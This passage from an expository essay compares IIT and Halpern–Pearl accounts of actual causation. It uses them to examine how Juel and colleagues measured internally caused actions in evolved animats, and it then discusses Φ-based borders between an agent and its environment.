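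The average gives every state the same weight, however unlikely or strange it is. By contrast, Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that structural equations alone are not enough and combines them with a theory of what is normal. One can then disregard imagined circumstances that are less normal than what happened. For example, if someone is given an antidote but no poison, the antidote is not a cause of their survival, because poisoning someone's drink is abnormal. The IIT calculation gives poison and no poison a probability of one half each.

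Weighting states equally can affect which node is the cause, as well as how strong the link is. Suppose a motor is an AND gate with inputs from a sensor and a hidden node, and the hidden node is on throughout the animat's life while the sensor is on half the time. When both are on and the motor comes on, the IIT cause is the pair, with 2 bits. If we instead weight the states by how often they occur, the hidden node contributes nothing because it was certain to be on. The sensor alone then reaches the maximum of 1 bit and becomes the whole cause.

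Albantakis and colleagues argue that a mechanism's history is irrelevant to a single transition. Their argument is convincing here, since switching off the hidden node would have stopped the motor. But someone asking why the animat moved at this moment rather than another would probably find the sensor a better answer, because the hidden node was on at both moments.

### What counts as background

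Every definition discussed here depends on a decision about what to take for granted. In a model of a forest fire, for example, a modeler would usually take the dry wood and the oxygen in the air for granted and treat the lightning and the match as possible causes. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different causes. They think this is an advantage, because people can then argue about which model represents the situation better.

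The IIT method also allows a choice of what to treat as background. If B's failure to shoot is treated as background in the gun case, A's loading no longer has any effect on the death, and the strength of C as a cause rises from 0.678 to 1 bit. For the motor with a sensor and a hidden node, treating either one as background makes the other the whole cause, so the choice can determine whether the cause is internal.

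McHugh (2020), in *Causality = time + modality + effective difference-making*, warns that parameters that depend on the interpreter leave causal reasoning open to manipulation. Juel and colleagues limit that risk by treating all the sensors and hidden nodes in every animat as candidate causes, and none as background. This makes their animats comparable, but a different choice could be reasonable for some questions about a single action.

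### Joint states

The Halpern–Pearl definitions allow a cause to have several members, but their minimality condition usually splits such a cause into smaller ones. The IIT method keeps joint causes when they are stronger than their parts, and it also searches for causes of joint events. One might object that these extra links are redundant, since knowing what each node does is enough to predict what the nodes do together.

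Albantakis and colleagues accept that the links add no predictive power but maintain that they help explain what happened. In their example, one gate comes on when inputs A and B match, and another comes on when B and C match. All three inputs are on, so both gates come on. The cause of the first gate's state is A and B together, and the cause of the second's is B and C together. Only the joint state of the two gates has all three inputs together as its cause, which reflects that all three matched. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the same joint state would have A, B and C as separate causes, which are the causes of the two gates listed together.

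This point is somewhat persuasive for animats, because a move consists of both motors' states together. An animat moves right only if M1 is off and M2 is on.

### When chance decides

Chance complicates all of these definitions. When the noisy copying gate stays off even though its input was on, its state has no cause inside the system under the IIT method, because the probability that the input was on drops from 0.5 to 0.1 given that the gate is off.

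Structural equations are deterministic, so the Halpern–Pearl definitions need extra variables to represent noise, and whether an input counts as a cause depends on how those variables are set up. Suppose a noisy gate that normally copies its input stays off when the input is on. If a single error variable made the gate reverse its input, turning the input off would have turned the gate on, so the input's being on caused the gate to stay off. If there are separate error variables for failing to come on and for coming on wrongly, and only the first error happened, turning the input off would have changed nothing, so the input was not a cause. Both models give the same probabilities. Philosophers are still working on definitions that handle chance directly. For instance, Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation* uses probabilistic causal models.

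McHugh describes a case that is difficult for the IIT definition too. A robot chooses at random between two streets, each leading to two roads, and then chooses a road at random. It takes 1st Street and then Road B. It could not have reached Road B from the other street, so under the but-for test, taking 1st Street is a cause of taking Road B. Many people reject this because taking 1st Street did not make the robot take Road B. They find the claim more acceptable if the robot follows a rule that always takes it from 1st Street to Road B.

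The IIT formula gives the link 1 bit in both robots, because taking 1st Street doubles the probability of Road B in each. The probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2 for the random robot, and from 1/2 to 1 for a robot whose rule leads to one particular road from each street. A cause is therefore guaranteed to be enough to produce its effect only in deterministic networks. The animats that Juel and colleagues evolved are deterministic, so this problem does not affect their results, but it would matter for animats with probabilistic gates.

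### The same animat under a rival definition

For a single motor in a deterministic animat, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and the IIT definition agree more than the table suggests. If only one set of nodes is just enough to produce the motor's state, changing any member of that set must change the outcome, because otherwise the remaining nodes would contain another sufficient set. Each member is therefore a separate cause under the modified definition, and no other node is part of a cause. At time step 15 of the trial that Juel and colleagues describe, the IIT cause of M1 being off was the joint state of the sensor S2 and the hidden node D, with 1.415 bits. If no other set tied with that pair, the modified definition would give S2 and D as two causes, and the sensor S1 would not be part of a cause under either definition. Under the original definition, S1 could be a cause, as A's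 loading is in the gun case, depending on the motor's logic table.

Using the Halpern–Pearl definitions would also remove the causal strengths, which the account measures in bits. Researchers could still count how many causes are sensors and how many are hidden nodes, but they could not weight each cause by its strength.

Ties would make a larger difference. If a motor is an OR gate whose two inputs, a sensor and a hidden node, are both on, the IIT cause is either the sensor (entirely external) or the hidden node (entirely internal), and it is undetermined which. Under the original definition, the two nodes are separate causes, while under the modified definition they form a single cause that is half external and half internal.

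A definition built for processes that unfold over time would change the account more. In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) criticise the Halpern–Pearl approach for ignoring dynamics and relying on interventions that are often impossible. They give the example of an Atari game with nearly 30,000 variables at each time step. They propose using recorded data to learn the minimum probability of a later event over all the actions that might follow. A cause must raise this minimum, and nothing that happens before the effect may cancel the increase. The variables involved in the cause must themselves contribute to the increase.

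Fatemi and Gowda's objection to interventions does not apply to animats, because anyone can set an animat's nodes at will. But they define an event as a change in one or more variables, so a node that stays in the same state cannot be a cause. In the maze animat that remembers which way to turn, a hidden node holds the doorway signal unchanged until the animat reaches the wall. That node's state can be a cause of the turn under the IIT definition, but under Fatemi and Gowda's, one would have to look for the cause in an earlier change, such as the signal's arrival at the doorway.

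## Measuring how much of an action was caused from inside

Under the IIT definition, the cause of a motor's state can include both sensors and hidden nodes, making it partly external and partly internal. To measure how much of the cause was internal, Juel and colleagues treated the hidden nodes as the animat's inside, which is open to dispute, and calculated the share of causal strength attributed to those nodes.

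This measure rests on a distinction Albantakis describes in the 2019 talk *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*. A movement is a reflex if its cause lies in the sensors, and an autonomous action if it has a strong internal cause. Any button click can be explained as neurons activating other neurons, which then triggered a motor response, whether the click was a reflex or a deliberate choice. Telling the two apart requires knowing which nodes caused the movement and how strongly.

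### Dividing the cause of one movement

The calculation starts with the state of the sensors and hidden nodes at one time step and the state of the two motors at the next. There can be up to three causes: one for M1, one for M2, and sometimes one for their joint state. Juel and colleagues divide the strength α of each cause equally among the nodes in its purview. If cause $i$ has strength $\alpha_i$ and a purview of $n_i$ nodes, of which $h_i$ are hidden, then

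$$\text{hidden strength} = \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{h_i}{n_i}, \qquad \text{hidden ratio} = \frac{\text{hidden strength}}{\sum_i \alpha_i}.$$

The remaining strength belongs to the sensors. For the move to the right at step 15 described earlier, the calculation gives these values in bits, with totals taken from unrounded figures:

| Motor state at step 15 | Nodes in its cause at step 14 | α | Hidden part | Sensor part |
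|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | S2, D | 1.415 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| M2 | S2, B, C | 0.415 | 0.277 | 0.138 |
| M1 and M2 jointly | S2, B, C | 0.415 | 0.277 | 0.138 |
| Total | | 2.245 | 1.261 | 0.984 |

Hidden nodes therefore account for 56 per cent of the strength. Calculating the ratio for each purview and averaging the three gives 61 per cent. Juel and colleagues define the hidden ratio of direct causes "per purview", which could mean either method.

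M1 contributes 63 per cent of the total strength, although M1 was off and M2 came on. The values in the table imply that M1 is off after three-eighths of the possible earlier states, while M2 is on after three-quarters. The rarer motor state gets more bits, so its cause has more influence on the hidden ratio.

Dividing α equally among the nodes in a purview is a simplification. Juel and colleagues did not calculate a separate α for the hidden nodes or the sensors in a purview, because neither group is the actual cause by itself. But the members of a cause can differ in importance. Suppose a motor turns on when a hidden node, A, and at least one of two sensors, S1 and S2, are on. If A and S1 are on and S2 is off, the cause is A and S1 together, with an α of 1.415 bits. Equal division gives each node half. But if the motor is on, A must have been on, which is worth 1 bit, while the probability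 that S1 was on rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, which is worth 0.415 bits. These values add up to the α of the joint cause, and dividing it in proportion to them would give A 71 per cent instead of 50.

If the node that must always be on were a sensor, and one of the other two inputs were the hidden node in the cause, the hidden share would be 29 per cent, whereas counting nodes would again give 50 per cent. A later version of the measure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

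### Following the causes back

Juel and colleagues use backtracking to find the causes of a movement's causes. They first combine the purviews of all the motor causes into one set. For the move at step 15, this set is S2, B, C and D. They then treat the state of this set at step 14 as the event to explain and search for its causes among the sensors and hidden nodes at step 13.

S2 has no cause in the network because the simulation sets the sensors from outside. B, C and D can each have a cause, and so can any joint state of them, for a total of at most seven causes. The nodes in those causes form the next set, and the search moves back another step. It stops when only sensors are left or when it reaches the fifteenth step before the movement. Juel and colleagues use this limit to compare movements made at different times, and they analyse only movements after step 15 of a trial.

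The result is a chart showing how much causal strength each node (column) contributes at each step (row). Adding up the cells gives the chain's total, sensor and hidden strengths, and the hidden ratio is again hidden strength divided by total strength. Juel and colleagues also count the distinct rows as a measure of complexity.

Their measure of duration is the chain's area in this chart divided by the total number of sensors and hidden nodes. If the area is the number of cells the chain fills, a chain running through a single hidden node for 15 steps has a duration of 2.5 in an animat with two sensors and four hidden nodes. A chain that filled three columns for five steps would have the same duration, so the measure reflects a chain's width as well as its length. It also depends on the number of sensors. The divisor is six with two sensors and five with one, so the same chain counts as 20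 per cent longer in a one-sensor animat.

Backtracking counts a remote cause at full strength even if it contributed little to the movement. B's share in the causes of the move at step 15 is only 0.277 bits, but if B were an AND gate that had come on because both of its inputs were on, its own cause would add 2 bits to the chain. A wide chain also has more joint states that can have causes, so its total strength can grow quickly.

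### A sensor, a hidden node and a motor

A small network with one sensor S, one hidden node A and one motor M shows what the two hidden ratios measure. M is an AND gate that comes on if A and S were both on at the previous step. When M comes on, the cause is A and S together, with a strength of 2 bits, split equally between them. The direct hidden ratio is therefore 1/2, regardless of what turned A on.

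In the first case, A copies the sensor with a delay of one step. A was on because S was on one step earlier, a link with a strength of 1 bit. The chain ends there because only a sensor remains. The chain's total strength is 3 bits, of which only 1 belongs to a hidden node, so the hidden ratio drops to 1/3. The motor was responding to two successive sensor readings, and A only held the first one for a step.

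Now let A be a latch, a node that comes on when the sensor does and then keeps itself on (A OR S). Suppose that S came on once, went off again, and came on a second time just before the movement. As long as S was off, the cause of A's being on was A's being on a step earlier, with a strength of $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits. The chain therefore stays inside the animat until it reaches the first sensor reading, which switched A on. If that reading came $k$ steps before A's part in the direct cause, the chain has

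$$\text{total} = 2 + 0.415k, \qquad \text{hidden} = 1 + 0.415(k-1).$$

The hidden ratio now depends on how long the latch has been on:

| How A works | When the earlier sensor reading occurred | Strength of the chain | Hidden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies S | 2 steps before the movement | 3 bits | 33% |
| Latch | 2 steps before | 2.42 bits | 41% |
| Latch | 6 steps before | 4.08 bits | 65% |
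| Latch | 15 steps before | 7.81 bits | 82% |
| Latch | more than 15 steps before | 7.81 bits | 87% |

In the last row, the search stops before it reaches the sensor reading that set the latch, and the final link counts as internal. In all the latch cases, the movement would not have happened without that first reading. The reading gets 0.415 bits if it lies within the 15 steps and nothing otherwise. A high hidden ratio shows that the causal process spent a long time inside the network, but the information it carried may all have come from outside.

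A signal can also spend several steps inside the animat without a latch. Suppose four hidden nodes form a line. The first copies the sensor, each of the others copies the node before it, and the motor copies the last. This is a delayed reflex. Its direct hidden ratio is 100 per cent, because the motor receives input only from a hidden node. Backtracking finds four hidden links and one sensor link of 1 bit each, so the hidden ratio is 80 per cent, almost as high as for the latch that held its state for 14 steps.

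Ties are also a problem for backtracking. If S had come on again while A was already on, it would be undetermined whether S or A caused A to stay on. The chain would end or continue depending on which was chosen. Juel and colleagues give no rule for such cases.

### The block-catching experiment

To find out whether harder tasks lead to more internally caused actions, Juel and colleagues evolved animats under three conditions:

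| Condition | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Size 1 | Size 3 | 2 |
| One sensor | Size 1 | Size 3 | 1 (the left one) |
| Hard task | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 2 |

The one-sensor condition changes only what the animat can detect, and the hard task changes only what it must do. In each condition, 50 separate populations of 100 animats evolved for 30,000 generations.

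The layout of the sensors explains why the other two conditions need more memory than the baseline. In the baseline, a single pair of readings can identify the larger block, so the animat needs memory mainly to work out which way the block is drifting. In the hard task, a block of size 3 or 4 can switch on both sensors at once. If the animat stands still, the size-3 block keeps both on for one step and the size-4 block for two, so the animat has to remember the first reading to tell them apart.

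A stationary animat with one sensor gets the same readings whether a block drifts over it from the left or the right. It can distinguish block sizes by how long the sensor stays on, but it has to move and combine readings from different positions to determine the block's direction.

By the last generation, 49 of the 50 baseline animats and 48 of the 50 hard-task animats correctly caught or avoided the block in at least 80 per cent of trials, but only 11 of the 50 one-sensor animats did. Average fitness, the share of trials handled correctly, was highest in the baseline and lowest with one sensor. For most later comparisons, Juel and colleagues used only those 11 animats to represent the one-sensor condition, because they wanted to study cases in which evolution had succeeded.

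The networks differed as earlier work on animats would suggest. Animats in the harder conditions had more hidden nodes with both incoming and outgoing connections. Connections among the hidden nodes were densest in the one-sensor condition and sparsest in the baseline, matching the order of difficulty. But the density of connections into the motors hardly differed between conditions. A direct cause can include only nodes that feed into a motor, so this wiring alone gives no reason to expect large differences in the direct causes.

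### The direct causes of the animats' actions

The two harder conditions still differed from the baseline, but in opposite directions. In the one-sensor animats, hidden nodes had more causal strength and the sensor had less, so the hidden ratio was higher than in either of the other conditions. The causes of their actions also included fewer nodes. In the hard task, the causes included more nodes than in the baseline, but their total and hidden strength were lower, and the hidden ratio was about the same.

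A cause can include more nodes and yet be weaker. In the move at step 15, for example, M2's cause includes more nodes than M1's but is weaker. A motor with a complicated logic function can be on after most earlier states, which keeps the strength low, and still need three or four particular inputs to guarantee that it is on.

Juel and colleagues attribute the larger purviews to context. An animat in the hard task has to classify four kinds of block but has the same three actions. The right action therefore depends on more of the network's state, and the causes spread across both sensors and hidden nodes. In the one-sensor animats, by contrast, memory has to make up for the missing sensor.

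This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. They had predicted that internal nodes would contribute more in both harder conditions, but in the hard task these nodes contributed less to the direct causes. They suggest that later work could compare single trials by block size, by direction of drift, and by whether the animat should catch the block. This could test their explanation, because if context enlarges the causes, purviews should be largest when the animat has to separate blocks that produce similar readings, such as sizes 3 and 4.

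Part of the higher hidden ratio with one sensor could be due to the number of nodes available. Four of the six possible members of a cause are hidden nodes in a two-sensor animat, compared with four of five in a one-sensor animat. If causes included nodes at random, the hidden ratio would rise from 67 to 80 per cent even with no difference in memory. The rise in hidden strength, measured in bits, is better evidence that the hidden nodes took on a larger role. But a motor with one fewer sensor as a possible input has to take its inputs from elsewhere, and a hidden node that merely relayed the remaining sensor would also raise the hidden strength. Comparing the hidden ratio with the ratio expected by chance would help to separate these possibilities.

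The averages also give every distinct transition equal weight, whether it occurs once or in hundreds of trials, and they include transitions in which the animat stands still. The direct-cause results therefore describe the range of things an animat does rather than what it does most of the time.

### The chains behind the actions

Backtracking came closer to the prediction. The table compares each harder condition with the baseline, using the 11 fittest animats for the one-sensor condition.

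| Measure | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength of direct causes | Higher | Lower |
| Hidden ratio of direct causes | Higher | Similar |
| Nodes in direct causes | Fewer | More |
| Total, sensor and hidden strength of the chain | Higher | Higher |
| Hidden ratio of the chain | Higher | No clear difference |
| Complexity and duration of the chain | Higher | Higher |

In both harder conditions, the chains were stronger, more varied and longer than in the baseline. One would expect this if the animats were using information from several steps back, and it agrees with the geometry of the task. The conditions again ranked in order of difficulty, with one-sensor animats highest and baseline animats lowest.

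These three findings are not independent. A chain's strength is a sum over up to 15 steps, so a longer chain will usually be stronger even if its individual links are not. A longer chain also has more rows that can differ from each other. The main result is probably that the chain of causes behind an action went back further in time, or through more nodes, before it reached the sensors.

Sensor strength rose above the baseline along with hidden strength in both conditions. In the hard task, the two rose roughly in proportion, so the hidden ratio did not clearly change. Juel and colleagues conclude that this task requires more involvement from both sensors and hidden nodes. The claim that harder tasks produce more internally caused actions therefore holds in both conditions if "internally caused" refers to the amount of internal causation in a chain, but only in the one-sensor condition if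 it refers to the internal share.

Selecting the fittest one-sensor animats affected all of the chain measures. The selection is reasonable for comparing successful animats, and the same threshold would have removed only three animats from the other two conditions. But it leaves 11 animats in the one-sensor condition and 50 in each of the others. It also limits the result to one-sensor animats that solved the task well. These had long internal chains, but having one sensor does not reliably produce such animats, since most of the one-sensor populations never solved the task well.

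Juel and colleagues counted a difference between two conditions as statistically significant if their 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. This criterion is strict because, as they point out, two samples can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. There could therefore be a small difference in the hidden ratio between the hard task and the baseline, even though they found no clear one.

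The programs for evolving the animats and for the causal analysis are freely available, so anyone could repeat the experiment. The later studies that apply the analysis to animats, including Albantakis's study of path-following animats and work that traces causes through the logic gates beneath the nodes, share an author with the 2019 experiment. They extend that experiment but do not independently replicate it. The laboratory that develops PyPhi has also published an online interactive demonstration of a small neural network that classifies inputs. The demonstration adds up causal strengths to show how much each neuron is involved, on average, in determining the output for a given class. The laboratory hopes to use such networks to develop approximations of the full analysis.

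### Whether causes of causes are causes

Backtracking follows a chain of links from one step to the next. We can conclude that everything in the chain caused the action only if causation is transitive, meaning that if X caused Y and Y caused Z, then X caused Z. Philosophers disagree about whether it is. In a common counterexample, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

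The same situation can arise in a Markov Brain where two hidden nodes, A and B, copy the sensor S. The motor M comes on unless B is on and A is off. B corresponds to the boulder's arrival, A to ducking and M to survival. If S is on at the first step, A and B are on at the second and M is on at the third.

The cause of M being on is A being on, with a strength of 0.415 bits, as in the poison and antidote example. The cause of A being on is the sensor, S, being on, with a strength of 1 bit. Backtracking therefore produces a chain of 1.415 bits, 71 per cent of which is attributed to the sensor. But the sensor made no difference to the outcome. If S had been off, A and B would both have been off, and M would still have come on. When the calculation goes directly from the first step to the third, S has no influence on M.

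Halpern's modified definition gives yet another answer, that S is a cause. It lets us hold B at its actual value while switching S off. A would then be off while B stayed on, so M would be off too. The disagreement is therefore about what causation across several steps requires, and a more accurate record of the network would not settle it.

Always calculating directly across several steps would avoid backtracking, but it ignores the states in between. Albantakis and colleagues note that it therefore cannot handle every question about causes that act through several paths, and they leave the role of those states to further work. Animats add a complication because the environment sets their sensors at every step. To calculate how the network's state at step 1 affects a motor at step 15, one has to decide what the sensors do in between. One could keep their actual readings, average over every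 possible sequence of readings, or simulate how the animat's own movements would have changed them, and these choices can give different answers.

Juel and colleagues leave open whether causation is transitive and say that answering this would require refining their method. Their results on the length and complexity of chains do not depend on the answer, because these measures describe how the network's activity developed from step to step. The hidden ratio of a whole chain is harder to interpret without transitivity. In the boulder network, most of the strength in that ratio's denominator comes from a sensor reading that was not a cause of the action according to the direct calculation. A hidden node several steps back could likewise add to the numerator without being a cause of the action.

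## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

The hidden ratio depends on a border between agent and environment that someone drew in advance. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter account would need a way to identify which nodes in a larger system make up the agent. In an animat, the designer's labels at least suggest an answer, but many systems have no such labels. The AI researcher Daniel Polani, in FQxI's *Mind and Machine*, gives the example of an ant colony. The autonomous system could be the single ant or the colony, and it is unclear what happens to that system if two colonies merge.

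IIT's answer is to calculate Φ for many sets of nodes and see which set is the most integrated.

### Calculating Φ for candidate sets

Any set of nodes can be a candidate, and each calculation applies to one state of the network. The calculation holds every node outside the set fixed in its current state, finds the TPM of the nodes inside, and then identifies the set's mechanisms. A mechanism is a node or group of nodes whose present state constrains both the set's previous state and its next one, in a way that the group's parts do not when separated. The set's cause-effect structure, $C$, is the list of its mechanisms, with what each constrains and how strongly.

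The next step is to divide the set into two parts and replace the connections from one part to the other with noise, while leaving the connections in the opposite direction intact. According to *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), the purpose of such a one-way cut is to test whether a part has both causes in the rest of the set and effects on it. A set of $n$ nodes allows $2^n - 2$ of these cuts, or 14 for four nodes. Φ is the damage done by the mildest one:

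$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cut}} D(C, C^{\text{cut}}),$$

where $D$ measures how far the structure changes. A set with a higher Φ than every set that overlaps it is a complex, and IIT treats its edge as a causal border.

In her 2019 talk, Albantakis gave the example of four connected logic gates, A to D. All four together have a Φ of 0.24. The pairs AB and AC have 1.0 each, the set ABC has the highest value, and the other eleven sets have zero. The border therefore runs between ABC and D. D and the other gates do influence each other, since otherwise the Φ of the whole would be zero, but some cut through the whole network has little effect. Later versions of IIT, such as the one in *System Integrated Information* (2022), can give different Φ values for the same network.

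### Why sensors and motors fall outside

Φ measures the effect of the cut that changes a set of nodes least. If a candidate set includes a sensor, one possible cut separates the sensor from the other nodes by removing every connection from them to it. No such connections exist, so this cut changes nothing and Φ is zero, however strongly the other nodes influence each other. Φ is also zero for a set that includes a motor, because the motor has no connections to the other nodes for a cut to remove.

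The same argument covers any set in which no path leads from some node X to some other node Y through connections within the set. The set can be divided so that one part holds X and every node reachable from X, and the other part holds the rest, including Y. No connection leads from the first part to the second, so a cut in that direction removes nothing and Φ is zero. Only a strongly connected set, in which a path leads from each node to every other, can have a Φ above zero. A feed-forward network contains no such set of two or more nodes. It may contain a node that feeds into itself, but Albantakis, in her 2021 study of path-following animats, defines Φ as zero for such networks.

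An animat's complex therefore consists only of hidden nodes. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) conclude that for an animat with three hidden nodes that all connect to each other, the sensors and motors technically belong to the environment. This border is much tighter than the one people usually draw around an organism, which includes its eyes and muscles.

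A set of nodes must be strongly connected to form a complex, but strong connection is not enough. For example, two hidden nodes, A and B, might each turn on if either the sensor S or the other hidden node was on. While S is off, A and B copy each other. Cutting either connection would make one node's next state unpredictable, so Φ is above zero. While S is on, both nodes turn on regardless of their previous states, so neither affects the other and Φ is zero. The pair is therefore a complex only while S is off, although the wiring never changes.

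### A definition of an agent in two parts

Juel and colleagues take their definition of an agent from Albantakis's 2018 work. An agent must be an open system with stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders, and it must be able to perform actions that originate within it. In her 2019 talk, Albantakis required only that the actions be partly caused from within, which is easier to satisfy because sensors often contribute to an action.

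Φ bears on the first part of the definition and actual causation on the second. A border is self-defined if it follows from how the nodes constrain each other rather than from an observer's choice, and a calculation for a single state can show this. Showing that the border is stable requires repeating the calculation for the states the system goes through. The pair A and B would do badly on stability, since its border vanishes every time the sensor comes on. The definition has no threshold for how stable a border must be.

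### Two animats with the same score

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017; published as a book chapter in 2018), the essay behind the definition, asks what a system needs in order to have goals. It compares two animats that caught or avoided every block correctly in the easiest block task of the 2014 study. One has only feed-forward connections between its nodes. The other has two hidden nodes that feed into each other and form a complex, with an average Φ of 0.11 according to a later talk by Albantakis. Both designs were common among the lineages that reached perfect performance.

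Albantakis argues that when an observer says either animat tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, the description comes from the observer and may correspond to nothing in the animat. It fits the behaviour perfectly because the animats were selected by this rule. An investigator could instead measure how much information the hidden nodes carry about the block's size or direction beyond what the sensors carry at that moment. A camera would score zero on this measure of representation, since it only copies its input. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden nodes reached only about 0.6 bits. But the investigator still chooses which features of the environment to look for, and the measure counts correlations whether or not they affect the animat's behaviour.

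Albantakis therefore turns to the constraints that the nodes place on each other. She finds a small entity with borders of its own in the recurrent animat, "a 'brain' within the Markov Brain", whereas the feed-forward animat is a cascade of switches, and any border around some of them would be arbitrary. She thinks that intrinsic goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms. The recurrent animat's two hidden nodes provide at most three, one for each node and one for the pair, so she does not claim that it has goals. She concludes that apparently purposeful behaviour is not enough to infer agency.

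The argument is weakest where it moves from integration to meaning. The two nodes do constrain each other, but one must also accept IIT's view that an integrated system exists for itself to conclude that information can mean something to the pair and could not mean anything to a feed-forward network. Someone who rejects that view can still use Φ to locate a tightly connected core.

### A border in a model of a yeast cell

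In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the same calculation to an existing model of how fission yeast controls its cell division. The model has nine nodes, each standing for a protein that is present (1) or absent (0). At each step, a node adds up its active activating inputs and subtracts its active inhibiting ones. It turns on if the result is above a threshold, turns off if it is below, and otherwise stays as it was. If the network starts in the right state, it runs through a sequence of nine states that corresponds to the phases of division.

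One node, SK, starts the cycle but receives nothing from the others, so it cannot belong to a complex. In the last state of the cycle, only five sets drawn from the other eight nodes have a Φ above zero. All eight together have the highest value, 0.431. A set of three nodes, with 0.090, and a set of six, with 0.001, are local maxima, meaning that adding or removing any node would lower their Φ. Both lie inside the eight-node set, which is therefore the only complex in the strict sense. However, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues accept a local maximum for autonomy, and require the highest value among all overlapping sets only for consciousness.

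The eight-node set is a local maximum in eight of the nine states. In the remaining state, Φ is undefined because the other nodes could not have produced that state without SK. The wiring alone does not explain this stability, because when only SK is on, which is a state outside the cycle, the only local maximum is a set of six nodes.

Marshall and colleagues then examined a reduced network, the "backbone", with only the connections needed to reproduce the same nine states. Two of its nodes have no outputs, so the Φ of the whole is zero. The other six form a local maximum in only three of the eight states. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a network can perform its function without being integrated, and that only the full network has the stable borders needed for autonomy.

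The two networks match only over the normal cycle, though. The full network reaches the correct final state from 378 of its 512 possible starting states, partly because of connections that the backbone lacks, so the two networks can behave differently after a disturbance. The yeast result therefore shows only that networks with and without a stable border can produce the same normal sequence.

Marshall and colleagues also caution that the model covers only a small part of a cell and has no membrane. In a fuller model, the membrane might fall inside the causal border, or it might be a background condition that merely helps the cell. They say that finding appropriate borders in such a model would be strong evidence for the method. Judging whether the borders are appropriate would require some independent idea of where a cell ends.

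### The same behaviour without a complex

Equivalent behaviour is easier to arrange in small networks. An earlier example used a latch, a single hidden node that comes on when the sensor does and then keeps itself on. We can replace the latch with the pair A and B described above and connect the motor to A instead. If A and B both start off, they are always in the same state, and A does what the latch did. The two animats then move at the same moments, and their movements have the same direct causes, with the same strengths and hidden ratio. But the pair forms a complex whenever the sensor is off, while the single latch never does.

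Any recurrent animat has feed-forward counterparts of this kind if they can be large enough. In the block task, two lines of copying nodes could store both sensors' readings for a whole trial, and a third line could track how many steps have passed. This would take about a hundred nodes. With suitable logic functions, the motors could use these nodes to produce the same movements as any recurrent network. Hidden nodes would help cause the movements, but the network would contain no complex, so there would be no agent under the two-part definition.

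Proponents of IIT accept this result. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, describe feed-forward systems that are functionally equivalent to conscious complexes but not conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015) make a similar claim about digital computers, even ones whose behaviour matched ours. Albantakis argues that how a system does something matters to its autonomy, as well as what it does. She points out that a group of independent modules can look the same as one unified system on measures of dynamics or information flow, so whether there is one system or several is a question about causal structure.

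Critics object to giving so much weight to structure that makes no difference to function. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, argue that a quantitative theory of consciousness should give the same result for isomorphic systems, which have the same pattern of transitions between states under different labels. Φ fails this test, and they see no justification for its dependence on the labels. (Sara Walker was also an author of the yeast study.)

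Two networks, each with two nodes, illustrate the objection. In the first, A copies B, and B takes the opposite of A's state. In the second, L switches at every step, and H switches whenever L was on.

| Step | First network (A, B) | Second network (H, L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 01 | 01 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |

Both networks then return to 00, so each repeats a four-step cycle, and they differ only in the labels of their third and fourth states. In the first network, each node influences the other and Φ is above zero. In the second, H never influences L, so Φ is zero.

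A defender of IIT can reply that the labels describe real parts. Switching L by hand can change what H does next, but switching H never affects L. In the first network, switching either node affects the other. This is a good reply once we have settled which physical parts are the nodes, but each node may itself consist of smaller gates.

Another, more deflationary explanation of why recurrence and sophisticated behaviour often go together is that recurrent networks are more compact. In *The unfolding argument* (2019), a blogger discussing a paper that criticises IIT suggests that the cortex is recurrent because it has to fit a lot of processing into a small space. If so, Φ could indicate whether a particular brain is conscious without being a reliable guide to other kinds of system. Evidence from animats also fits this explanation. Albantakis notes that recurrent networks need fewer nodes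 and connections than equivalent feed-forward ones, and her animats could have at most four hidden nodes. Under such a limit, evolution would favour recurrence whether or not it made the animats agents.

Judging agency by behaviour alone, however, requires a border between the agent and its environment, because one has to decide what counts as a system's inputs and outputs before comparing its behaviour with another's. This is not a problem for animats, where the simulation labels the sensors and motors, but it is for the ant colony, where the location of the border is still in question.

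Using the complex as the agent's border would also require changing the hidden ratio, because hidden nodes outside the complex would count as environment. In the delayed reflex, a signal passes along a line of four hidden nodes to the motor. Its direct hidden ratio would fall from 100 per cent to zero, which seems right for a reflex. The single latch's ratio would also fall to zero, which is harder to accept because the latch can hold a sensor reading for the rest of the trial.

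### Other ways to draw the border

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Given the blanket's state, the outside gives no further information about the inside. According to Albantakis, an animat's sensors and motors form a Markov blanket in the traditional, causal sense. The hidden nodes are then the inside, with or without loops, and Juel and colleagues assumed this same border. But any set of nodes in a causal network has a Markov blanket, so having one does not single out an agent.

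The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes systems that persist by minimising free energy, roughly a measure of how unexpected their sensory inputs are. It treats the Markov blanket as the boundary of such a system. Albantakis argues that an animat's sensors and motors are not a blanket in this sense, because the animat does not organise itself. Only evolution optimises its network, which stays fixed while the animat lives. She leaves open whether the principle could apply to such a network in some other way.

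Krakauer and colleagues, in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), a preprint of an article published in 2020, treat an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. The simplest measure of this kind is the mutual information between successive states of a set of nodes $V$,

$$I(V_{t-1}; V_t) = H(V_t) - H(V_t \mid V_{t-1}),$$

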